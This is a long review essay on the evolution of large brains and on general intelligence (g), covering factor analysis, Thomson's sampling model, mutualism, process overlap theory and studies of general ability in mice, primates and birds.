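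A bigger worry is that the comparison may be unfair. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, object that studies of this kind compare Western children with captive apes that grew up without European styles of social interaction. The two groups differ in both species and upbringing, so either could explain a gap in social scores. This is Macphail's problem of contextual variables again, and it is worst on the tasks where the children did best.

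It is also unclear how much the tasks reveal about brain size. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the tasks to 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised to find results largely comparable to those of apes, whose brains are much larger. Either apes' larger brains add little to these skills, or the tasks are too crude to detect what they add.

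### Models of the human case

Human brains are the hardest to explain by comparing species, because their expansion happened only once and a single case cannot produce a correlation. Brain size tripled in our lineage over about four million years. In 2018, Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner instead built a mathematical model of people who divide their energy between growing a brain, growing a body and reproducing, and who use their brains to obtain more energy. They varied the problems these people faced to see which produced brains and bodies of human size. They concluded that ecological challenges had driven human brain expansion more than social ones had, and that culture may have strongly promoted that expansion.

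González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, extended this approach to evolution over time. Starting from the brain and body sizes of australopithecines, early relatives of our genus, the model reproduces those of seven hominin species. Selection in the model acts on ovarian follicles that mature late in development, not directly on brain size. Brain size increases because the two traits are genetically correlated. That correlation appears only under certain conditions, including a challenging environment and something like cumulative culture, in which each generation adds to the knowledge of the previous one.

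This result is strange, and relying on it yet would be unwise. *Why did the human brain size evolve* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) recommends judging such models by how well their predicted growth and evolution match the data, and this one does well. But a good match shows only that a set of causes could have produced human brains. Other causes might produce the same sizes, and to find out, researchers would need to build them into rival models and compare the predictions.

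### What the cause of a large brain can tell us

Even if social life enlarged primate brains, human intelligence need not be social intelligence applied to other things. Natural selection favours any change that helps with the problem at hand, and the same change may help with many others. A monkey that can keep more in mind while it watches a quarrel may also be able to keep more in mind while it works out how to open a nut. If González-Forero's 2024 model is right, selection did not even favour large brains for solving problems, yet people can solve a great many problems with them.

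It is no safer to infer general intelligence from brain size. Separate pressures could enlarge the parts of the brain that handle faces, finger movements and memory for places, producing a large collection of specialised mechanisms. *Phylogenetic comparative analysis of the cerebello-cerebral system in 34 species* suggests instead that humans may have the ordinary primate design on a larger scale, with new abilities emerging from the way its parts work together, though the paper presents this as speculation. Either account could be true whether the original pressure came from social life, finding fruit or culture.

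Testing animals on problems unrelated to the supposed pressure would give better evidence. Researchers could test closely related species that eat similar food but live in groups of different sizes, using both social tasks and physical puzzles. As with the food-storing birds, an advantage only on the social tasks would suggest a specialised ability, and an advantage on both kinds of task would suggest a broader one. The orang-utan study used this method on a small scale, and its result points towards a broader ability, but researchers would need to repeat the comparison with many independent pairs of species.

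Breeding experiments would be more decisive, because the experimenter chooses the selection pressure. Powell and colleagues cite work in which biologists bred guppies for larger brains, and a related study in which a larger brain helped male guppies learn to find a mate. Biologists could instead breed animals for success at a single task, such as finding their way through a maze, and test whether their descendants also improved at unrelated tasks. If they did, and if better eyesight, hunger or calmness could not explain the improvement, selection for one task would have produced a broad ability. Damaging the brain regions that had grown would then help show whether one mechanism served all the tasks or several had changed together.

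## The general factor in human test scores

Researchers can't run breeding experiments on people, so the main evidence on whether humans have a broad mental ability comes from comparing their scores on different tests. The basic tool is the correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores go together. To calculate it, researchers convert each score to the number of standard deviations it is above or below that test's average (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average). They then multiply each person's two converted scores and average the products. If people who are above average on one test are usually above average on the other, the correlation is positive. If scores on the two tests are unrelated, it is about zero.

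In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and were also better at telling musical notes apart. Later researchers found the same pattern in tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, memory and the ability to rotate shapes in the mind. When a large and varied group of people takes a set of different mental tests, almost all the correlations between scores are positive. Psychologists call this the positive manifold, and *Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) describes it as perhaps the most replicated result in psychology. It is a problem for premise 3 of the argument from niches, which requires abilities to vary independently.

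### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis looks for a small number of dimensions, called factors, that would account for a table of correlations. Spearman's version has one general factor, g, and treats each test score as a mixture of g and something specific to that test:

$$x_i = \lambda_i g + \sqrt{1-\lambda_i^2}\; s_i$$

Here x is a person's score on test i, s is the part specific to that test, and λ is the test's loading, which measures how strongly the score depends on g. All the quantities are in standard deviations, and g and the specific parts are uncorrelated with one another. To find the correlation between two tests, multiply their equations and average over people. Every term that contains a specific part averages to zero, and g² averages to 1, so only the product of the two loadings is left:

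$$r_{ij} = \lambda_i \lambda_j$$

If three tests have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, their correlations are 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. Researchers start with the correlations and calculate the loadings from them. Multiplying 0.56 by 0.48 and dividing by 0.42 gives 0.64, the square of the first loading. A squared loading is the share of the variation in a test's scores that g accounts for. The average share across these three tests is about 50%, and Kovacs and Conway put the usual figure for large, diverse batteries at 40% to 50%.

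Three tests are too few to check the model, because there are three loadings to choose and only three correlations to match. With four tests, the model predicts that the correlation between tests 1 and 3 multiplied by the correlation between tests 2 and 4 should equal the correlation between tests 1 and 4 multiplied by the correlation between tests 2 and 3. Spearman found that his data came close to this pattern and took it as evidence for a single factor.

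One factor could not explain all the correlations in larger test batteries. Vocabulary and reading comprehension, for instance, correlate more strongly with each other than either does with mental rotation. In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed several separate "primary mental abilities" instead, but these also correlated with each other. Many later models therefore have a hierarchy, with individual tests at the bottom, groups of related abilities in the middle and g at the top.

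Kovacs and Conway point out that a table of entirely positive correlations always yields a general factor on which every test loads positively. This is a theorem, so finding g in such a table adds nothing to the discovery that the correlations are positive. It remains an open question whether each person has some real property, called causal g, that produces these correlations.

### The evidence for g

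The largest survey, a 1993 reanalysis of more than 460 sets of test data by the psychologist John Carroll, found a general factor at the top of the hierarchy. The result does not depend much on which tests researchers choose. In 2004 Wendy Johnson and her colleagues extracted a g from each of three batteries taken by the same 436 adults, and the three versions correlated almost perfectly. When they repeated the analysis on 500 Dutch seamen with five batteries, the correlations were at least 0.95, except for those involving a battery of four very similar reasoning tests.

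Test scores also predict how people do outside the tests. Ian Deary and his colleagues reported in 2007 that, among some 70,000 English children, g at age 11 correlated at 0.81 with general performance in school exams at 16. Mental ability correlates less strongly with job performance. For years psychologists cited a 1998 estimate of 0.51, but in 2022 Paul Sackett and his colleagues argued that such estimates relied on excessive statistical corrections and lowered the figure to 0.31. *Transcriptome-wide and stratified genomic structural equation modeling identify neurobiological pathways* lists income, health and longevity among other outcomes associated with g.

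So g is stable and useful, and anyone who calls IQ tests meaningless has to explain these results. But they don't show that g is a single cause of test performance, because a summary such as physical fitness can be useful without having a single cause. Kovacs and Conway compare g to socioeconomic status, which also predicts health and school results but is only a summary of income, education and occupation.

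### Thomson's dice

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed how the same correlations could arise without any general cause. In the later version of his model, the mind contains many small, independent elements, which he called bonds. Each test draws on a random share of them, and a person's score is the sum of the elements drawn.

Suppose there are 1,000 elements, each varying equally between people. Test 1 draws on 640 of them and test 2 on 490. Because the draws are random, about 49% of test 1's elements, or roughly 314, will also be in test 2. These shared elements are the only reason for the scores to correlate. The correlation is the number shared divided by the square root of 640 times 490, which is 560, and the result is 0.56. In general, if the tests draw shares p of N elements:

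$$r_{ij} = \frac{N p_i p_j}{\sqrt{N p_i}\,\sqrt{N p_j}} = \sqrt{p_i p_j}$$

A third test with a share of 0.36 completes the set.

| Pair of tests | One-factor model | Sampling model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.8 × 0.7 | √(0.64 × 0.49) | 0.56 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.8 × 0.6 | √(0.64 × 0.36) | 0.48 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.7 × 0.6 | √(0.49 × 0.36) | 0.42 |

Adding more tests does not help to separate the models, because a share is a squared loading and Spearman's prediction about four tests holds in both. Agreement between batteries does not help either, because a large battery draws on nearly the whole pool of elements, so two large batteries should give almost the same general factor.

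Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, had made the point earlier with real dice. He and his students threw 145 dice for each of 36 imaginary boys and added them up in different combinations to give each boy scores on ten "tests". Of the 145 dice, 109 counted towards only one test and the other 36 towards between two and five, so there was no general factor. By Spearman's criterion, a general factor should give a value of 1, and Thomson's scores gave an average of 1.04. Spearman objected that Thomson had arranged the overlaps by hand. Thomson had done so, but only to show that the criterion could not distinguish a general factor from overlapping smaller ones. He warned readers against concluding that general ability was a fiction, and called its existence "an entirely open question" as far as the mathematics went.

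Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, defends Spearman. He argues that an element able to contribute to any test is already a piece of general ability, so Thomson had divided g into pieces and put it back together. He is partly right, because the total of a person's elements correlates with the three tests at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, exactly as g does. But two people can have the same total while being strong in entirely different elements, and a scientist who looked in their brains for one shared property would not find it. The disagreement is therefore about more than words. *Measuring mental capacity* similarly concludes that the two models are statistically indistinguishable but imply radically different accounts of how the brain works.

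Correlations between test scores therefore cannot establish causal g. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) suggests that other features of the data might help. If one factor were responsible, people's expected scores on many tests would lie along a single line, whereas Thomson's model allows them to spread out in every direction. Noise in actual scores would make the line hard to see, and the note offers this approach only as an idea for future work.

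### Abilities that help each other grow

Thomson's model shows what is mathematically possible, but it explains little about how the mind works. A reader quoted in *g a statistical myth* says he would find such arguments more compelling if they came with a credible account of thinking that fits the data without anything resembling g. Two more recent theories try to provide such an account.

In 2006 van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, compared the mind to a lake. Suppose a biologist finds that lakes with cleaner water also have more fish and a greater variety of plants. Factor analysis would yield a general factor of lake quality, but the likely explanation is that each of these things helps the others. Mental abilities may do the same during childhood. A better memory makes it easier to learn strategies, for example, and good strategies make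 better use of memory. Van der Maas and colleagues call this mutualism, and they model it with an equation that biologists use for populations:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1-\frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + \frac{a_i x_i}{K_i}\sum_{j \ne i} M_{ij}x_j$$

Here x is the current level of ability i, a is its rate of growth, K is the limit it would reach alone, and M is how much ability j helps it. An ability stops growing when it reaches its own limit plus the help it gets from the others.

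The simulation included 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. Each person's 16 limits were independent, so a high limit for memory did not make a high limit for language more likely. When the abilities did not help one another, the final scores did not correlate. When each ability helped every other slightly (M = 0.05), the correlations were close to 0.5, and a single general factor fitted the data well.

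With these settings, each ability's final level is proportional to its own limit plus a fifth of the sum of all 16 limits. All of a person's abilities share that sum, so it raises or lowers them together, and the expected correlation between any two is 0.51. As in Thomson's model, one person's sum may be high because of memory and another's because of language.

Mutualism predicts that having more of one ability speeds up the growth of another. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (Kievit et al., 2017) tested this in 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom were tested twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started with better vocabularies improved more at reasoning puzzles, and those who started out better at the puzzles improved more in vocabulary. Mutualism fitted these changes better than a model in which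 g drives both abilities or one in which people use their reasoning ability to acquire knowledge. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) found the same pattern in 227 children aged six to eight. It also used a simulation to show that data like these could have favoured the rival models if those had been true.

This is better evidence than correlations at a single point in time, because the rival theories make different predictions about growth. But the children weren't randomly assigned larger vocabularies, so a good school or a home full of books might explain both a child's early vocabulary and later progress in reasoning. The results also show only that abilities help each other, and causal g could still produce part of the positive manifold.

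### Shared bottlenecks

Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory is closer to Thomson's. In this theory, solving a test question takes several mental processes. Some are specific to a domain, such as picturing a shape. Others are executive processes, which keep a goal in mind, direct attention and suppress distractions. On this account, test scores correlate because many different kinds of test involve overlapping sets of executive processes. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, no single process is needed for every question on every test.

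The theory also treats these processes as bottlenecks. A person has to succeed at each part of a question, so the probability of a right answer is the product of the probabilities for the parts. Suppose someone has a 90% chance of handling the spatial part of a puzzle but only a 30% chance of keeping track of the instructions. Their chance of solving it is 27%, and even perfect spatial ability would raise it only to 30%. This would explain why tests correlate more strongly in groups with lower average ability, where weak executive processes cause more of the errors on every kind of test.

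The psychologist John Duncan found errors of this sort in an experiment where people watched two streams of letters and digits and read aloud the letters on one side. Towards the end of each trial, a plus or minus sign told them which side to watch next. People with above-average scores on a reasoning test hardly ever ignored the sign, but nearly everybody more than one standard deviation below average ignored it. Those who ignored it could still repeat the instruction afterwards, so they had understood and remembered it without acting on it.

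Other results suggest that several processes are involved. Kovacs and Conway cite work in which very simple mental tasks each correlated weakly with g, typically at no more than 0.3, but not with one another. If they all measured one underlying property, we would expect at least weak correlations among them. Measures of working memory correlate much more strongly with g, at up to 0.8. This fits the theory, because working memory tasks need several executive processes at once.

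According to process overlap theory, g does not cause test performance, but people do use the same executive processes for verbal, spatial and numerical problems. The theory therefore doesn't support premise 2. Someone can reject a single general ability without believing that the mind consists entirely of specialized parts.

### Genes and brains

If causal g exists, we might expect to find it in biology. *Genomic insights into the shared and distinct genetic architecture of cognitive function* looked at whether the same genetic variants are associated with performance on 12 tests from UK Biobank, a large British health study. A model with a single genetic factor fitted poorly, scoring 0.71 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit and researchers usually want more than 0.95. A model with three correlated factors scored 0.96. This counts against Spearman's original model but not against a hierarchy,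 because there might be a general factor above the three. The number of factors also depends on the tests. In *General dimensions of human brain morphometry inferred from genome‐wide association data*, a single genetic factor fitted seven tests well.

All these accounts predict that the same genes will be associated with scores on many different tests, so finding such genes would not show which one is correct. In Thomson's model, a gene that strengthens one element affects every test that draws on it. In the mutualism model, a gene that raises the limit for memory ends up raising vocabulary too.

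Researchers have found only partial candidates for a physical basis of g. The brain study found a genetic correlation of just 0.21 between g and the general dimension of whole-brain volume. Arthur Jensen, one of the best-known defenders of g, thought it reflected the speed of mental operations. Others have proposed the condition of the brain's white matter, the fibres that connect its regions, but Kovacs and Conway say this explains only about 10% of the variation in g.

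Kovacs and Conway's strongest evidence against a single ability is that brain damage can impair a person's spatial skills and spare their verbal ones, or the reverse. Jensen's version of g is compatible with this, because he thought of g as a property, like speed, that affects many mental processes, and not as a process itself. He also used the same evidence against Thomson, whose model seems to predict that brain damage will slightly impair every ability.

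### Gardner and Gould

The psychologist Howard Gardner is one of the two best-known critics of g, both of whom wrote for a wide readership. In *Frames of Mind* (1983), he argued that people have several relatively independent intelligences, including musical, bodily and interpersonal ones. He pointed out that brain damage can destroy one and leave others intact, and that some people are prodigies in one area and ordinary elsewhere. He attributed the positive manifold partly to tests that measure little besides language and logic.

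In 2006 Beth Visser and her colleagues gave 200 adults two tests for each of eight intelligences on Gardner's list. Most of the linguistic, logical, spatial, naturalistic and interpersonal tests had substantial loadings on a general factor, which is hard to reconcile with Gardner's claim that the intelligences are independent. The bodily and musical tests had weaker loadings. Gardner replied that many of the tests still relied on language and logic. He has a point, but his theory needs tests on which the intelligences are independent, and he has not supplied them. The most defensible part of his case is that g accounts for less of the variation in scores when the tests cover a longer and more varied list of abilities. The mutualism model can accommodate this, because its general factor shrinks when groups of abilities help each other only slightly and disappears when the groups don't help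 each other at all.

In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the biologist Stephen Jay Gould objected mainly that psychologists had turned a statistical summary into a thing in the head. He wrote that his own age, the population of Mexico and the price of Swiss cheese had all risen over the previous decade, so factor analysis would find a strong but meaningless general factor in them. He also argued that g depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. We can describe a position on a map equally well by its distances north and east or by its distances north-east and north-west. Similarly, when Thurstone placed his axes near clusters of related tests, the general factor vanished.

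Gould's second objection is weaker, because Thurstone's clusters correlate with one another and the general factor therefore reappears one level higher. His first objection was right that correlations do not prove a common cause, for the reasons Thomson had given in 1916, but this does not show that there isn't one. Gould's examples, such as the price of cheese, correlate because they all rise over time. A shared trend of that kind cannot explain why one adult outscores another on both vocabulary and mental rotation on the same afternoon.

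### Differences within one species

Premise 3 is false as a description of the abilities that psychologists usually test in people, whatever causes the positive manifold. If three tests correlate with each other at 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42, a composite that weights them equally correlates at 0.91 with one that weights them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. People's ranks would change somewhat, but a person near the top of one list would rarely be near the bottom of the other.

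None of this refutes premise 2, because g describes only how people differ. Suppose everybody has an inborn mechanism for recognising faces, and it adds 50 points to everyone's score on a test of faces. The average rises by 50, but everybody's distance from the average stays the same, and so does every correlation. Nearly all of a mind's abilities could come from specialised mechanisms like this one, and factor analysis would not detect them. Kaufman's results with card puzzles are consistent with this, since subject matter and general intelligence both affected people's scores.

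Kovacs and Conway make the same point by imagining the last survivor of a meteor strike. She could still reason and remember, but she would have no g because there would be nobody for her to differ from. Jensen agreed with this part of their view. He wrote that one can discover a mental process by studying one person, but must study many people to discover a factor.

For the same reason, g is not a scale for measuring other minds. A person's score is a position among other people, and abilities that go together in people need not go together in other minds, as with the sea otter's tool use. Researchers can look for a general factor among chimpanzees or AI systems, but it need not be the same factor in each group, and finding it would not show how to compare a chimpanzee with a person.

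The pattern need not even hold between groups of humans. *Binet's Error* argues that the differences between older and younger children come from different mechanisms than the differences between children of the same age. Scores have also risen very unevenly over the generations, a rise known as the Flynn effect. According to Kovacs and Conway, people gained as much as 15 IQ points per generation on some reasoning puzzles, but only two or three points in half a century on vocabulary and mental arithmetic. Within a generation, people who are good at one of these tend to be good at the others, so a prediction based on that pattern would have been that the scores would rise together across generations.

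## General ability within and between animal species

Fernandes, Woodley and te Nijenhuis (2014), in *Differences in cognitive abilities among primates are concentrated on G*, write that the great majority of studies that looked for a general factor of intelligence "within and among primate taxa" found one. That phrase covers two questions: whether individuals of one species who do well on one task also do well on others, as people do, and whether species that rank high on one ability also rank high on others.

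Two traits can go together within a species but not between species. Larger albatrosses tend to have both longer wings and longer legs than smaller ones, and the same is true of flamingos, but albatrosses have longer wings and shorter legs than flamingos. Traits can also go together only between species. Chimpanzees might be better than lemurs at both remembering and reasoning, even if the chimpanzees with the best memories were no better than other chimpanzees at reasoning.

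Premise 4 of the argument from niches is about comparing species, so studies that compare species test it more directly than studies of individuals within a species. Human test scores might correlate because some children have better schools and more books than others. Studies of individual laboratory mice are useful because they can show whether scores correlate without those differences.

### Individuals of the same species

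Most of the evidence comes from mice. One common set of five tasks tests whether a mouse can learn to fear a signal, learn to avoid something unpleasant, get through a maze, tell smells apart and find its way in a pool of water. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) lists the results of these and similar tests. In 2003 Louis Matzel and colleagues tested 56 mice and found a general factor that explained 38% of the variance. A 2008 study of 241 mice found the same figure, but some of those mice took extra spatial tasks, which revealed a separate spatial factor. But when Charles Locurto and colleagues gave 60 mice six different tasks in 2003, they found no general factor, and the largest dimension in their data explained only 19% of the variance.

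These percentages are easy to misread. Most animal studies use a relative of factor analysis that finds the weighted sum of scores capturing as much of the variation as possible. If there are k tasks and every pair has the same correlation r, the share of the variance this sum captures is

$$\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}$$

With five uncorrelated tasks, the share is 20%, and a share of 38% requires an average correlation of only a little over 0.2. With ten tests, as in a typical human battery, a share of 45% requires an average correlation of nearly 0.4. So the percentages for mice and people can be similar even when the correlations between abilities differ greatly.

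The mouse factor could also reflect something other than ability, such as calmness or strength. In a study of 43 mice, Matzel and colleagues found that it had little to do with fear, senses or physical condition, but that mice with high scores explored more, which might have helped them find the answers sooner. But in a later experiment, exposing young mice to 12 new environments made them more exploratory as adults without improving their general scores. In another study, the factor predicted how well mice could work out what an unfamiliar item meant by ruling out the familiar ones, which is some evidence that it involves more than simple learning.

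Amici, Barney and colleagues (2012), in *A Modular Mind?*, object that the tasks in mouse studies are nearly all spatial. This criticism is fair for some studies, including one from 1998 whose five tasks all involved escaping from water, but less fair for the commonly used set of tasks, which includes some involving smells and signals of danger.

In contrast, *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* (Rochais, Schradin and Pillay, 2023) found no significant correlation between any two of six measures of attention, problem-solving, learning and self-restraint in 143 wild mice in a South African semi-desert. The largest dimension explained 20.4% of the variance, compared with about 17% expected if the six measures were unrelated. That dimension did not predict which mice survived the dry season, but some of the individual tests did. Mice that quickly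 learned to push open a door to get back to their nest lived longer, while those that opened more lids to get food died sooner.

This counts against a strong general factor in striped mice, but some of the tests could hardly have revealed one. Of the 135 mice that took the door test, 122 passed in the minimum number of trials, so there was almost no variation to correlate with scores on other tests. Only 63 mice took the self-restraint test.

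### Monkeys and chimpanzees

Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009), in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, gave 11 tasks to 22 cotton-top tamarins, which are small South American monkeys. The task most closely related to the general factor had a loading of 0.54. In that task, a monkey found food behind the same barrier five times, then watched the experimenter put it behind a different one. Grabbing a swinging raisin had the lowest loading, 0.25. Averaging the squared loadings shows that the factor explained about 13% of the variation in a typical task, far less than in people.

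All 11 loadings were positive, but none could have been negative, because the statistical model calculates each one as the square root of a share of variance. A better test is whether the monkeys' general scores predict which of two monkeys will do better on a given task. They did so 64.5% of the time, ignoring ties. When Banerjee and colleagues ran the same calculation on random scores 10,000 times, only 2.4% of the runs predicted more accurately. The tamarins therefore probably have a general factor, but a small one.

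A study of 30 rhesus macaques found a much larger general factor, which explained 48% of the variance across six tasks. But the monkeys ranged from young adults to animals aged 29 or more, and their general scores fell with age. Aging may have produced part of this factor by making the older monkeys worse at all the tasks.

The results for chimpanzees conflict. In 2010 Herrmann and colleagues analysed the scores of 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-olds on 15 tasks from their earlier comparison of the two groups. A single factor did not adequately explain either group's scores. The chimpanzees' scores fitted a spatial factor and another that combined some physical and social tasks, while the children's fitted separate spatial, physical and social factors. In 2014 William Hopkins and colleagues gave 99 chimpanzees 13 tasks from a slightly modified version of the same battery and found a general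 factor. They estimated that genetic differences accounted for about half of the variation in it, and their results held up when they retested 86 of the animals two years later. But a reanalysis of their data gave loadings on the factor from 0.05 to 0.61, so at least one task was almost unrelated to it.

Burkart and colleagues consider the 2010 result inconclusive because scores on some tasks hardly varied. The result is also hard to interpret because the test battery showed no general factor in human two-year-olds. They may not have one, but the battery may just be bad at detecting it.

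Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, argue that reducing many scores to a few dimensions can mislead researchers who apply the method incorrectly. They combined 555 correlations from earlier studies and found an average of about 0.19. By the formula above, a battery of six tasks with that average correlation would produce a dimension that explains 33% of the variance. Some researchers treat anything over 30% as evidence of general intelligence, so they could report a general factor even when the typical correlation is quite weak.

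### Giving animals the same task twice

A weak correlation can mean that two abilities are unrelated or that the tests measure them badly. In *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2018) investigated this by giving 31 young pheasants nine tasks, some of which were nearly identical. In one task, the birds learned that a well with a green ring around it held a mealworm and a well with a blue ring did not. Another task differed only in using yellow and pink rings, yet the correlation between the birds' scores on the two was −0.07. After the experimenters switched the rewarded colour in each pair, scores on the two tasks correlated at 0.13.

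If scores on a test barely correlate with scores on its near-copy, they are unlikely to correlate strongly with anything else. A test's reliability is the correlation we would expect between two equivalent versions of it. The correlation that researchers observe between two abilities is the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1R_2}$$

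If two abilities have a true correlation of 0.6 but each test has a reliability of 0.25, the observed correlation will be about 0.15. In a small sample, researchers could easily conclude that the abilities are independent.

Unreliable tests can also make a general factor appear where there is none. With few animals and noisy scores, some tasks will correlate by chance, and a researcher who chooses those tasks will find a factor. Van Horik and colleagues found no significant factor across all nine of their tasks. They then tested all 84 possible sets of six tasks, and 14 produced a significant factor that explained between 29% and 36% of the variance, about as much as other studies have reported as evidence of general intelligence. But the factor mostly reflected two tests of motor skill and one of the switched colour tasks. Birds that did well on these tended to do badly at reaching around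 a transparent barrier, although that task and the switched colour task are both supposed to measure self-restraint.

The pheasant study has the same weakness it warns about, since with only 31 birds, a correlation of −0.07 is compatible with a true value of nearly 0.3. They were also the only birds, out of 200, that completed all 290 trials. So the study doesn't show that pheasants lack general ability, but it gives a good reason to test each ability more than once before concluding either way.

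### Ranking species from published reports

Noise in individual scores matters less when comparing species, because averaging over many animals removes much of it. In 2006 Robert Deaner, Carel van Schaik and Valen Johnson combined published experiments on 24 genera of primates, covering nine types of task. Genera that did well on one type of task tended to do well on the others. In 2007 Deaner and colleagues compared this ranking of genera with several measures of brain size. Overall brain size predicted the ranking best, and brain size relative to body size did worse.

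Later papers disagree about how strong the 2006 result was. Amici and colleagues say that a single factor explained about 85% of the variance. Banerjee and colleagues describe 85% as the share of comparisons between two genera that the general ranking predicted correctly. The second description is more likely to be right, because Banerjee and colleagues compare the figure with their own 64.5% for tamarins. It also makes the result more modest, since guessing would be correct half the time.

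Deaner and his colleagues had to rely on experiments from many laboratories, which had not tested every genus on every task. Reader, Hager and Laland (2011), in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, used reports of primate behavior instead of experiments. They searched more than 4,000 articles for cases of innovation, social learning, tool use and extracting hidden food, and added published cases of deception. This gave them five measures for 62 species. All ten correlations between the measures were positive, from 0.51 to 0.74, and a single dimension explained over 65% of the variance. When they allowed for shared ancestry, it still explained 53%. High scores seem to have evolved separately at least four times, in capuchins, baboons, macaques and apes.

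People have watched some species much more than others, which may bias these comparisons. Chimpanzees are among the most studied primates, and they account for 60% of all recorded primate innovations in *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* (Lefebvre, 2013), a review of similar work on birds and primates. If every extra year of observation produces more reports of tool use, deception and innovation, the three will correlate across species even if they have nothing else in common.

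Reader and colleagues dealt with this by predicting the number of reports for each species from the number of articles about it, then using the difference between the actual and predicted numbers. According to Lefebvre, macaques drop out of the top group for innovation after a correction of this kind, while chimpanzees and orang-utans remain far above the average. But a count of articles is an imperfect measure of how much a species has been studied. If the count is too low for one species, all five of that species' scores will be too high, and the error itself will create a correlation between the scores. Reader and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with five different measures of research effort and got much the same results. The results were also similar without the great apes, whose behaviour observers may be quicker to call clever.

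Shultz and Dunbar looked at the same behaviours but recorded only whether each had been seen in a species, so a hundred reports of tool use count the same as one. This keeps a few famous species from dominating the data, though observers are still more likely to have seen a rare behaviour in a species they have watched for decades.

The best defence against reporting bias is evidence that does not depend on counting reports. Across 18 species, Reader and colleagues' scores correlated at 0.6 with Deaner's ranking from laboratory tests. Lefebvre describes similar checks in birds, using records of more than 2,300 innovations, such as blue tits opening milk bottles to drink the cream. Groups of birds with more recorded innovations also made fewer mistakes in experiments where the rewarded option changed. Reporting bias could not easily produce these results, so some primates and birds are probably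 more flexible than others in several ways at once.

It is less clear how far this extends beyond the behaviours counted. Reader and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not show whether spatial ability varies independently of the other abilities. This is a serious gap for testing the argument from niches, because memory for places is the standard example of a specialised ability in birds. The five measures are also all behaviours that people readily recognise as clever. A set of measures that included navigation, memory for stored food and echolocation might not produce one dominant dimension.

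Reports also record what animals do, which can be less than they are able to do. Rooks apparently don't use tools in the wild, but they do in captivity. A species like this may score low only because its niche gives it little reason to use the ability.

### Seven species on the same tasks

Amici and colleagues compared species more directly, on the same tasks. They analysed results from 99 animals: chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas, orang-utans, spider monkeys, capuchins and long-tailed macaques. The 17 tasks fell into four domains, which required the animals to resist an obvious but wrong choice, remember where food was, follow food hidden under a moving cup, or choose the cloth or string that would pull food towards them.

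General differences between species, such as one species doing better than others in every domain, explained 17% of the variance. Domain-specific differences, such as a species doing unusually well in only some domains, explained another 17%. Differences between individuals of the same species explained less than 4%. The remaining 66% was error, which is unsurprising given that some tasks gave each animal only one or two trials.

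Some rankings reversed between tasks. Capuchins were better than macaques at choosing the right cloth or string but worse at following the moving cups, so which species has the higher composite score could depend on how the tasks are weighted. But chimpanzees and bonobos did better than macaques in all four domains, so no reasonable weighting of these tasks would put macaques ahead of them.

It is not clear why Amici and colleagues found domain-specific differences when Deaner and colleagues had not. Amici and colleagues reran their analysis with species rankings instead of individual scores, and the difference remained. They suggest that their own tasks were simpler. A complicated task may draw on several abilities at once, which would make species' strengths look more alike than they are. They also gave the species a similar range of tasks, so there were fewer gaps that might hide a specialised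 strength.

In the study by Amici and colleagues, four of the six experimenters collected data in only one domain, so an experimenter who was unusually good at keeping one species interested could have made that species look specialised. When Amici and colleagues restricted the analysis to the three monkey species, which one person had tested, domain-specific differences still explained 13% of the variance. This makes it less likely that differences between experimenters explain the result, though the analysis covered only three species.

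### The debate over Burkart's synthesis

Burkart and colleagues combined the evidence on individuals and species to explain how general intelligence could have evolved. They assume that the earliest vertebrate minds may have consisted of specialised mechanisms. A general learner seems a poor replacement for these, because it needs brain tissue that uses a lot of energy, takes time to learn and may learn useless things. Their solution is a version of the cultural hypothesis about large brains. They add that a young ape learns which things around it matter by watching its mother, so its general learning is less likely to be wasted.

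They also distinguish two kinds of module. Primary modules are evolved mechanisms that develop in much the same way throughout a species, such as a young cat's tendency to hunt small moving objects. Secondary modules are skills that an animal learns and then practises until they become automatic. Chimpanzees in communities that use tools see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically similar chimpanzees elsewhere do not. This difference suggests that the skill is learned, even though it is automatic, like reading in Heyes's account.

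Burkart and colleagues are fairly confident about general intelligence in rodents and more cautious about primates, where they think researchers have done too little to check what the general factor represents. Some of the commentaries published with their article rejected its starting point. David Shuker and colleagues objected that the article confused how a mind works with a statistical pattern in behaviour. In their view, general intelligence is an abstraction from test scores, and finding it in mice or monkeys gives no evidence about which mental processes these animals have or how those processes evolved.

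This objection is right about what correlations alone can show, in animals as in people, but Burkart and colleagues also use other evidence. For example, the mouse factor's link with reasoning by exclusion is evidence about what high-scoring mice can do, although it still doesn't show that a single mechanism is responsible.

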